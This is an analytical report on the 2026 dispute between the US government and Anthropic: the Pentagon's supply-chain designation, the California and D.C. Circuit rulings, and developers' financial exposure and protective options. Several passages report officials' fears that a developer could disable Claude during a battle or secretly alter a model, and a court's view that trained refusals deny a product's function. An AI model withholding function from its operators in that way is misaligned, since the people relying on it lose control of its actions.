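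Britain has spent mainly on its own machines and people. The government has committed £2 billion to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew about tenfold in the first year. It also launched a £500 million fund for British AI companies in April and plans a £750 million national supercomputer. A group of British firms is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a leading developer's training cluster. That capacity is enough to run good models and evaluate them, but the government does not claim in its official plans that Britain will match the American developers.

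The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight Falcon models. But it still relies on American chips and, despite its wealth, has chosen to stay close to Washington and accept its conditions.

### Training a national model

Training a frontier model is out of reach for most states. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and on that trend large runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A state would have to pay again for each new generation of models and compete with the leading developers for researchers.

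Catching up with an older model is much cheaper. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. Even if chips did not improve, a model that takes $1 billion of computing today would take about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. But by then the state could probably download a better model for free. A national model at that level is worth the money mainly as insurance in case developers stop publishing good weights.

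Woodward and Rogoyski write that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to an independent frontier model. This is convincing for single countries but less certain for the European Union, which plans four or five clusters of 100,000 chips, the size they describe as normal for frontier work in 2026. The Union's main difficulty may be political. To train one leading model, its members would have to give most of that capacity to a single team for months, while companies and universities in every member country asked for a share. They would also be competing with companies that have far larger clusters, such as SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 has about 550,000 chips.

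Fine-tuning an open-weight model on national data costs only a few million dollars. India, for example, supports the developer Sarvam, whose models work in Indian languages and serve health care and education. A fine-tuned model can do local work better than Claude, but the state still depends on whoever publishes the base model.

### What a government with domestic suppliers can use

The US government doesn't have to fear a foreign export order, but two of these remedies would also help it. With a copy of a closed model in its own cloud, it could keep using the model after the developer withdrew, and a stored open-weight model would still be available if several developers withdrew. In June the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling American national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.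 Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this is very close to what they recommend to states that depend on America.

Other remedies for dependence on a foreign supplier are less applicable when a government buys at home. A domestic buyer can secure notice periods and help with leaving a supplier through an ordinary contract, without a treaty. It has little reason to train its own frontier model when several domestic companies already train them, unless none will sell it a model that behaves as it wants. Agencies within one government can pool computers more easily than countries can, because that government can settle their disputes.

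None of this would have helped an American agency keep Claude in February, when the president ordered agencies to stop using it. An open-weight model from NVIDIA would have let such an agency continue its work, because the order named only Anthropic. But the president could also order agencies to stop using NVIDIA's models, and a stored copy is no use to officials who are not allowed to run it.

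## Why close integration exposes the developer, and what it can do about it

When a president orders agencies to drop a model, the developer loses customers too. Anthropic was in that position in February 2026, and its Pentagon contract was a tiny part of what it stood to lose. A developer that works closely with national security agencies needs their clearances, sells to companies that sell to them, and often runs its models on their contractors' servers. The government can use each of these ties to hurt the developer.

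### Direct sales

The simplest thing a government can do is stop paying. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of the company's revenue, which Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts at roughly $14 billion a year as of February 2026. Multiplying the first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* by four gives a share nearer 0.5%. Some agencies also accessed Claude through partners, so the government's true share was somewhat higher.

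A developer protects itself against this loss by having other customers. Anthropic had many, and PitchBook (2026) put businesses at 80% of its revenue and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts above $1 million a year. A small company that sells mainly to the military lacks this protection, and would have to design a second product for a different market to get it.

### Customers who also sell to the state

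Many of those businesses have their own government contracts, which they could lose if their products contain a banned model. Figma, a design software company, told investors in May that it had built the AI features in its products for federal agencies on Claude, and that the designation might hurt its government sales (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026).

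A contractor may drop a model even if it doesn't believe the ban is lawful. Suppose Claude saves a contractor $1 million a year over the next best model, and the contractor earns $50 million a year from defence work. The contractor is better off dropping Claude if keeping it raises the chance of losing that work by more than 2 percentage points. Hegseth gave contractors good reason to think the risk was higher than that when he announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later held that the statute doesn't authorise such a broad ban, but contractors couldn't count on that in March.

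Many of them began looking for ways to stop using Claude. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about dealing with it. Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue.

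Anthropic was asking the court for help, so it had a reason to give a high estimate. Its annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by the time it filed draft papers for a share sale, before mid-June, so the dispute did not stop its growth. But the court had suspended most of the measures on 26 March, and revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

A developer can gauge its exposure by estimating how much of each kind of business it would lose. The figures below are for a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

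| Source of revenue | Yearly revenue | Share that leaves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| Contractors' government work | $1 billion | 90% | $900 million |
| Contractors' other work | $3 billion | 30% | $900 million |
| Everyone else | $15.9 billion | 1% | $159 million |

The total loss is about $2.1 billion, and the government's own contract accounts for only 5% of it. Contractors' other work is the easiest part to protect. If contractors were confident that a ban covered only their government products, perhaps 5% of that work would leave instead of 30%, which would save the developer $750 million. The developer can help by making it easy to run a separate government version of a product on another model. This takes engineering time and makes a model such as Claude easier to replace everywhere, but it gives worried contractors an alternative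 to canceling everything.

### Clearances and approvals

The state also controls the approvals that classified work requires, and it can refuse a new one quickly. On 28 February, a day after the president's order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The state can make an existing approval worthless without revoking it, by ending the work that required it. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its Top Secret facility clearance, and the Pentagon broke with the company about seven and a half months into their two-year agreement.

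The government normally has to follow set procedures before it bars a contractor. Congress replaced these with other safeguards in the supply-chain statute at issue in California. The California court wrote that Congress presumably did so because it expected the law to be used mostly against foreign adversaries. The court held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to a hearing before the designation. Anthropic got a temporary order 17 days after it sued, but a final judgment took almost six months, and the second designation stayed in force. A company with less money might have lost its customers before it won its case.

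### Owners and hosts with government contracts

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that units of Google and Amazon each owned at least 10% of its stock. At its November IPO, Amazon's stake was 14.7% and Google's was 13.7%, and Amazon held notes that could have raised its share to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion.

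Both companies also signed classified agreements with the Pentagon in May. An official could therefore put pressure on Anthropic through its owners, who have their own contracts to protect.

Anthropic's share structure limits what the owners could then do. Its business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The disadvantage is that ordinary shareholders cannot remove the leaders even if a dispute with the government is ruining the company, so some may pay less for the shares.

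Amazon and Google probably have more influence over Anthropic as cloud hosts than as owners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that customers who bought through cloud marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). A ban that cut Anthropic's sales could therefore cut its funding too.

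These ties also give the hosts a reason to resist government pressure to drop Claude. Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have forbidden Amazon and Google to host it. By complying, Amazon would have damaged its investment in Anthropic and lost about $11 billion a year in revenue, if the AWS spending is spread evenly over ten years. An ordinary contractor would lose far less by dropping Claude.

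Even a large investor may act in ways that hurt the developer. Media reports in June said that Amazon took its researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the White House and that the export order followed. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by then Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, had committed up to $25 billion more, and owed more than half of its record quarterly profit to the company. Analysts told Roytburg that Amazon loses little when Anthropic has setbacks because it also sells competing models. Amazon may have just found the results alarming, and by some accounts it told Anthropic first. Whatever its motive, a host that tests a developer's models and talks to officials can set off government action that the developer doesn't expect.

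A developer can spread its work over several hosts so that no single one can cripple it. But it then has to make its models run well on different companies' chips, and most hosts large enough to be useful are also government contractors. Large partnerships can also attract antitrust regulators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw such scrutiny.

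### Powers that need no contract

The June export order covered models that Anthropic was selling to the public and to cyber defenders, so a developer with no government customers would have been just as exposed. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) says that future rules could also stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, or require it to add technical controls on access.

Checking users' nationality would let a developer keep serving Americans under another such order, but would require the developer to collect sensitive data about millions of people.

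On 24 February, Hegseth also warned that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to give defence orders priority. He would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two bans. The threat seemed inconsistent with the designation he announced three days later, which treated the company as a danger to national security.

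It is unclear whether the Act would reach that far. An order could perhaps cancel a contractual ban on a copy the Pentagon already had. But compulsion works less well on a laboratory that has to invent its next product than on a factory that makes a known one. To get a model that refused less, or next year's model, the Pentagon would need Anthropic's researchers, who could resign.

The government could also take the company over. The Constitution lets it seize private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Buying all of Anthropic's shares at its target valuation would cost $1.4 trillion, but Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the government might pay much less.

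The share structure that protects Anthropic's leaders from their investors could also make it cheaper for a government to take control of the company. The founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single share that gives no right to profits, so a court might struggle to put a high price on it. Seizing that share wouldn't be enough by itself, because the trust elects most of the board, and any seizure would bring years of litigation. Many of the researchers might also leave, and the company could then no longer make the future models the government wanted.

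### Investors

Anthropic had to describe these risks to investors before its November share sale. In the prospectus, it said that the February order and the designation might cause "material revenue losses", and that restrictions like those of June could return (Reuters, in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also listed investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that customers might also put off buying or demand extra protection in their contracts.

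Companies list almost every risk they can think of in their prospectuses, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that government contractors routinely mention changes of policy. Anthropic's warnings deserve more attention than most because the government had already taken both of the actions they describe.

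Officials can also hurt a publicly traded developer simply by criticizing it. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a hostile remark that took 1% off the share price would cost shareholders, including staff who hold shares, $14 billion, or 70 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

Investors have not abandoned Anthropic so far. A spring funding round valued it at about $965 billion, after the Pentagon had designated it a risk, and by November it was targeting a valuation almost 50% higher. That rise followed very fast sales growth, so it doesn't show that investors thought the political risk was small. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic did not promise to change course and expects to keep speaking out about AI policy. Its leaders can take that position because shareholders can't outvote them.

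### What integration adds

Some of these dangers come from working with national security agencies, but others would threaten any American developer.

| The state's hold | With no defence work | What close integration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | None | The contract, which was under 1% of Anthropic's revenue |
| Customers who sell to the state | Exposed through any contractor that uses the model | More products built on the model for agencies |
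| Clearances and approvals | None | 18 months of vetting with little value elsewhere |
| Owners and hosts | Exposed if they are contractors | Joint government services that the host also wants to protect |
| Export licences | Fully exposed | Little |
| Compulsion or seizure | Exposed in law | A reason for the state to use these powers |
| Investors | Exposed to any hostile official | More occasions for a public quarrel |

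A developer that gave up defence work would therefore escape the two forms of government leverage that harmed Anthropic least, but would remain exposed to most of the more harmful ones. Integration does the most damage by giving the state a motive to use its leverage. The Pentagon would have had little reason to care about Anthropic's usage policy if Claude had not been the only model on its classified networks.

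### Whether power shifts once the developer has invested

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar problem for mining and oil companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host country needs the company's money and skill and offers good terms. Afterwards the company can't take the mine away, everybody knows it works, and local people have learned to run it. The government then raises taxes or demands a share. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

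The timing in Anthropic's case is consistent with this. The Pentagon accepted both bans until a few months after the July 2025 award, then told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions.

Sunk investment explains little of this, though. Anthropic's spending on clearances and integration must have been small compared with its revenue, and it offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Hegseth's January memorandum made the same demand of every supplier, including companies that had invested little in classified work. The Pentagon's alternatives, however, had changed. At the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Emerson's account of dependence fits these events better than Vernon's.

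A mine also keeps producing for a government that takes it over, but a model is out of date within months, so a developer regains some bargaining power each time it releases a better model. On 17 April, seven weeks after the president's order, Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing how to work together on Mythos.

In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin found that foreign manufacturers did not generally lose bargaining power over time as mining companies had, a similar limit to Vernon's idea. Changing technology is a plausible reason.

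Vernon's idea does apply to what the Pentagon could keep, because a customer can use what it learns with its first developer when it switches to a rival. By 2026 the Pentagon had Maven's software and data connections, staff who knew how to work with a language model, and a good idea of which tasks suited one. Much of that experience came from using Claude, and most of it was still useful after ChatGPT took over.

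Gerald Salancik's *Interorganizational Dependence and Responsiveness to Affirmative Action* (1979) found that large American defence contractors that relied more on government sales tended to respond more readily to federal policy on employing women. This suggests that dependence on government sales affects how ordinary contractors behave. Anthropic had under 1% of its revenue directly at stake, so by that measure it should have been hard to pressure, and it did refuse.

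Government customers can also give a developer some protection against a bad year in the private market. In *Government as Customer of Last Resort* (2020), Jim Goldman found that federal purchases helped steady American firms during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. A developer that turns government work away gives up that protection. Anthropic, whose revenue rate more than tripled in a few months, had little need for it in 2026, but a developer whose sales had stalled might need it.

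### Selling through partners, selling less, or declining some work

A developer that sells through an integrator invests less of its own money. In the earlier bargaining example, the developer needed a price of $50 million to break even, including $30 million for integration. If an integrator with its own clearances paid $25 million of the integration cost, the developer would break even at $25 million. It could then enter even if it expected the state to use threats to push the price down to $35 million. The integrator will want a share of the price in return, and it will know the customer better than the developer.

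Partners give much less protection against exclusion, because the state can tell them which suppliers to use, and an integrator that can easily swap models has little reason to refuse. The Pentagon's designation barred Anthropic as a subcontractor as well as a contractor. At the State Department, officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub".

Limiting direct sales to the government would barely reduce the developer's exposure. In the table of the invented developer's losses, ending the government contract in advance would remove $100 million of a $2.1 billion exposure. To reduce the rest, the developer would have to turn away contractors, which for a company such as Anthropic would include Amazon and Google. It would be more practical to track how much revenue comes from customers with government work and keep enough cash to survive losing the revenue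 most at risk.

Declining particular kinds of work is more useful. A developer might offer the military translation, software and cyber defence but stay out of live operations, where any disagreement becomes an emergency. Michael could not have warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle if the military had never used Claude in one. The developer would lose little direct revenue, but it would miss the chance to learn how soldiers use such systems, and a rival with fewer restrictions would probably take the work.

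A developer can reduce its exposure by declining before the customer has built anything. This doesn't guarantee protection, since Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always contained the two bans. Declining every military contract would not have prevented the June order either.

### Agreeing how to part

Early exit terms can protect the money a developer spends on integration. Suppose integration costs $30 million, which the developer recovers evenly over 24 months, and the contract requires the state to repay the unrecovered part if it leaves early. If the state leaves after seven and a half months, it owes about $20.6 million. The state will want a lower price in exchange, or will refuse to pay if the developer is at fault, so the contract has to define whether the developer is at fault when it declines a use.

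Agreeing in advance how the developer will help a government stop using its products protects the developer as well as the government. President Trump told Anthropic to be helpful during the six-month phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences", although the company had already offered to help. With a written schedule, both sides could have referred to the same list of duties.

A contract mainly governs what the state does as a customer. The California court treated the measures against Anthropic as an exercise of sovereign power, so it applied stronger constitutional protections than a contractor usually gets. No exit clause would have stopped the president from posting his order or the Commerce Department from sending its letter. A developer needs courts, allies in Congress or a product that officials don't want to lose to counter such actions.

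### Acting with rivals

The Pentagon could not avoid a ban that every leading developer insisted on. But their unity would be fragile, because the first developer to drop the ban would win the work. If four developers each had a 90% chance of holding firm and decided independently, all four would hold firm only 66% of the time. With eight developers, it would be 43%. The real chances are probably lower, since OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon.

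Competitors who agree on the terms they will offer a customer also risk breaking antitrust law, which would give the state more leverage over them. They face less legal risk when they jointly petition a court or legislature. In the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations. When Anthropic filed its main brief in April, nobody had yet filed a brief supporting the government.

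This kind of help is easy to give because nobody has to give up a contract. The trade associations also joined in because their members feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. They wanted limits on the state's power to punish a supplier, which every supplier can support. Few of them had any stake in Anthropic's two restrictions, so a developer that wants allies should probably contest the punishment and leave its own restrictions out of the dispute.

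### Being hard to replace

A developer whose model is much better than its rivals' can expect the state to hesitate before excluding it. The government's interest in Mythos so soon after the break supports this. The protection is hard to maintain, since the developer has to stay ahead with every generation, and it can disappear within a month if a competitor releases a better model.

Being hard to replace also has a drawback that the other protections lack. A state that can easily replace a developer will punish it by taking its business elsewhere, but a state that can't has more reason to use compulsion. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both at the same meeting. A developer whose model became indispensable to the armed forces would have less to fear from a supply-chain-risk designation and more to fear from the Defense Production Act.

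## How the US government used its hold over Anthropic, and what it gained

Hegseth's two threats in February 2026 began a campaign in which the US government used many of its powers over Anthropic. The company's lawsuits later put emails, orders and internal memoranda on the public record, so outsiders can follow what officials did almost day by day and compare it with what they gained.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

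The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about whether the Pentagon and Anthropic should expand their business by putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop all its usage restrictions for both the department and its contractors. From 4 December Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these negotiations respectful throughout.

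Both sides were blunter in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or else use the Defense Production Act against it. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure.

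The two threats were inconsistent, but they made some sense as pressure because together they threatened Anthropic with serious harm whether or not the Pentagon could replace Claude. The threat of compulsion later hurt the government in court, where Judge Lin treated it as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

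### The announcements and the formal designations

President Trump posted his order to the federal agencies at 3:47 pm on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth posted a little over an hour later, announcing the designation and the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Under that ban, a company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude for its payroll would have had to give up one or the other.

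The formal papers were much narrower. In a letter dated 3 March, Hegseth barred Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, directly or through another contractor. He also made a determination under a second statute, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic told the appeals court that it did not receive that determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

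The contract talks were still going on. On 2 March, Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic a hostile party. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, he sent Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed.

### Two statutes with different definitions

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a risky supplier. Lawfare traces the older one to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

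| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Safeguards | Consultation with officials and notice to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which can come later if the need is urgent |
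| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review these decisions |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 Act covers an agency's own contracts and the subcontractors who do work for the agency. Neither law lets a defence secretary forbid a military contractor to buy the supplier's software for uses unrelated to its military work, such as payroll.

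### The California ruling

Judge Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law on 26 March. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all its main claims except the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

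Most importantly, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

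Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the company became a greater risk as it grew more hostile "through the press". Officials had also announced the punishment on social media before they began the formal process. Lin thought this made little sense unless they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

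One step in Lin's reasoning is weaker. The government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. But Hegseth had told the company on 24 February that he would designate it if it refused, which implies that he would not if it agreed. Although the lawyers' argument casts doubt on the reasons the government gave in court, it is poor evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had agreed.

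### The appeals ruling

The designation under the 2018 Act remained in force throughout. On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

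On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. Katsas's opinion for the D.C. Circuit begins with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task creates a supply-chain risk, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that only the company's conduct matters under the law.

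Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but this did not help its case because Judge Katsas was considering future versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

The majority also thought the Pentagon had good reason not to try milder measures. In the majority's view, Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of going through the slow and uncertain process of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic received no notice before the decision, but the majority held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind.

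Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the preceding words, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced it would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat.

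The majority has a reasonable argument from the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older law says "an adversary", and a company can "extract data" without meaning any harm. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If openly refusing to help make nerve gas counts as manipulation, the definition covers all of them, and the secretary must judge for himself which suppliers are dangerous. The requirement to consider milder measures could restrain him, but the majority let him satisfy it here by explaining that such measures would take time.

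Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could not use this Act against a supplier that openly restricts its product. The department would lose little, since it can decline to buy the product and require its contractors not to use it. The legal writer Kevin Frazier also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

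### Two rulings that partly conflict

The rulings on the two statutes can both stand. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the older law. Contractors may therefore use Claude for their commercial work but not in what they supply to the Pentagon, and civilian agencies may buy Claude again.

The courts' constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin held that Anthropic had a right to be heard before the government labeled it a risk, while the D.C. Circuit held that a hearing afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had to act quickly. Lin also found that Anthropic's speech was a main cause of its punishment, but Katsas found no causal connection and wrote that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

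The judges disagreed partly because they were reviewing different acts. Katsas reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and he gave little weight to Hegseth's insults on social media. Lin also reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which was the harshest measure.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main argument for a rehearing is that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation.

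### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Nobody has published a figure for what Anthropic lost. The largest certain loss is the rest of the Pentagon agreement. If the Pentagon had been spending the full $200 million at an even rate, about $138 million remained.

Anthropic's estimate of "multiple billions of dollars" in lost 2026 revenue assumed that all the measures would remain in force. They all remained in force for only 27 days, from the president's order to Lin's injunction. The estimate may have been reasonable at the time, but nobody can now check it against events. In its November prospectus, the company still described material losses as a possibility.

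Anthropic's rapid growth hid any damage the dispute did to its sales. Its annualized revenue rose by about $33 billion between February and mid-June. If it would have risen by $36 billion without the dispute, an outsider could not have detected the missing $3 billion. The new users who arrived after the break probably made up for little of any loss, because most users of a free chatbot pay nothing, while the contractors who were thinking of leaving paid a great deal.

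Anthropic's share sale in November shows that the government did not cripple the company, though a developer with slower growth might have fared much worse. The California injunction was probably Anthropic's most valuable protection.

The costs may still be rising. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors could lawfully keep Claude for commercial work, but some will find it cheaper to drop the model than to prove they have kept it out of their defence work.

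### Mythos as counter-leverage

On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its new Mythos model for cyber defence. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei's talks at the White House took place ten days after the announcement. News reports from about that time, cited by the California court, said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA, like the National Security Agency, was starting to deploy it.

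NASA was free to do this because Lin had suspended the president's order in March. The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, which was still excluding Anthropic under the 2018 Act. Obtaining an Anthropic model may not have violated that exclusion, because the Act governs purchases and Anthropic was giving national security customers some of its help for free. Either way, officials at the agency evidently thought the model was worth having.

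Lin went a little too far in seeing the interest in Mythos as a sign that the government didn't believe its own warnings. An analyst who uses Mythos to look for software flaws can check each one before acting on it, while a commander who relies on Claude during an attack may have no time to check. A cautious government could accept a supplier for the first job and reject it for the second, but it would find banning the supplier from every agency much harder to justify.

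In the earlier bargaining example, a state with both a second source and a threat could push the price of a $100 million service down to zero, leaving the developer with a $20 million loss. Suppose the developer releases a model that makes its service worth $160 million, while the second source is still worth $70 million. By the same formula, the price rises to $30 million and the developer gains $10 million. The better model gives the developer leverage only until the rival catches up. Once the second source is worth $130 million, the price falls back to zero.

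Mythos got Anthropic meetings and new government users, but the Pentagon kept the designation and defended it in court through the summer. Anthropic was in a poor position to demand more. If it had withheld Mythos until the Pentagon lifted the designation, it would have done what Michael had warned about, denying the government a tool in order to get its way.

The government could also restrict the model itself, as it did in June with the export order on Mythos 5. A government has a stronger reason to control a model that gives its developer leverage.

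### What the Pentagon gained

Anthropic never accepted the term Hegseth demanded. The Pentagon got it from other companies, first from OpenAI and then in the eight agreements of May.

| What the Pentagon could gain | Result | Whether it needed the designation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's consent to all lawful uses | Not achieved | The threat failed |
| The same term from other developers | Achieved, with some limits for OpenAI | Probably not |
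| Main classified systems that don't rely on Claude | Achieved by October, according to Palantir | No |
| Contractors' defence products free of Claude | Ordered, but nobody has published the result | It helped |
| Wide power to exclude suppliers | Won 2–1, with a request for rehearing pending | Yes |

OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of the break, before the formal designation, and Hegseth had already mentioned his many other vendors at the February meeting. So the Pentagon could probably have gotten its new suppliers and preferred terms by ending one contract and signing others. Lawfare remarks that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to drop a vendor.

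The designation covered, in a single order, every product containing Claude that other companies sold to the Pentagon, which ending a contract with Anthropic could not have done. The department could have changed those companies' contracts one by one, but that would have taken longer, and some contractors would have argued.

The appeals ruling may be the Pentagon's most valuable gain, though it was not among Hegseth's February demands. If the ruling survives, future defense secretaries can exclude any developer whose models are trained to refuse requests in ways they consider a risk. They will be able to use that threat in every negotiation, even with companies that have done nothing to offend them.

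The government's actions led to a hurried replacement of Claude during a war and a federal judgment that senior officials had violated the First Amendment. The government also lost much of its leverage over Anthropic, because a threat of exclusion is most effective before anyone carries it out. By the end of March, Anthropic had already endured the announcement, a court had suspended most of the measures, and Anthropic's remaining customers had seen the company survive. When officials wanted its help with Mythos in April, they had to offer cooperation.

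### Protection, punishment or warning

The government's defenders see the designation as ordinary prudence. Thayer, who filed the only brief on the government's side in the appeals court, argues that a vendor may criticise the government and decline its business but can't keep control over lawful military uses. The best evidence for this view is the Pentagon's uncertainty about the overseas operation and about having to call Anthropic for exceptions. A military buyer with those doubts has good reason to change supplier, and to ask its contractors to do the same in weapons and intelligence systems.

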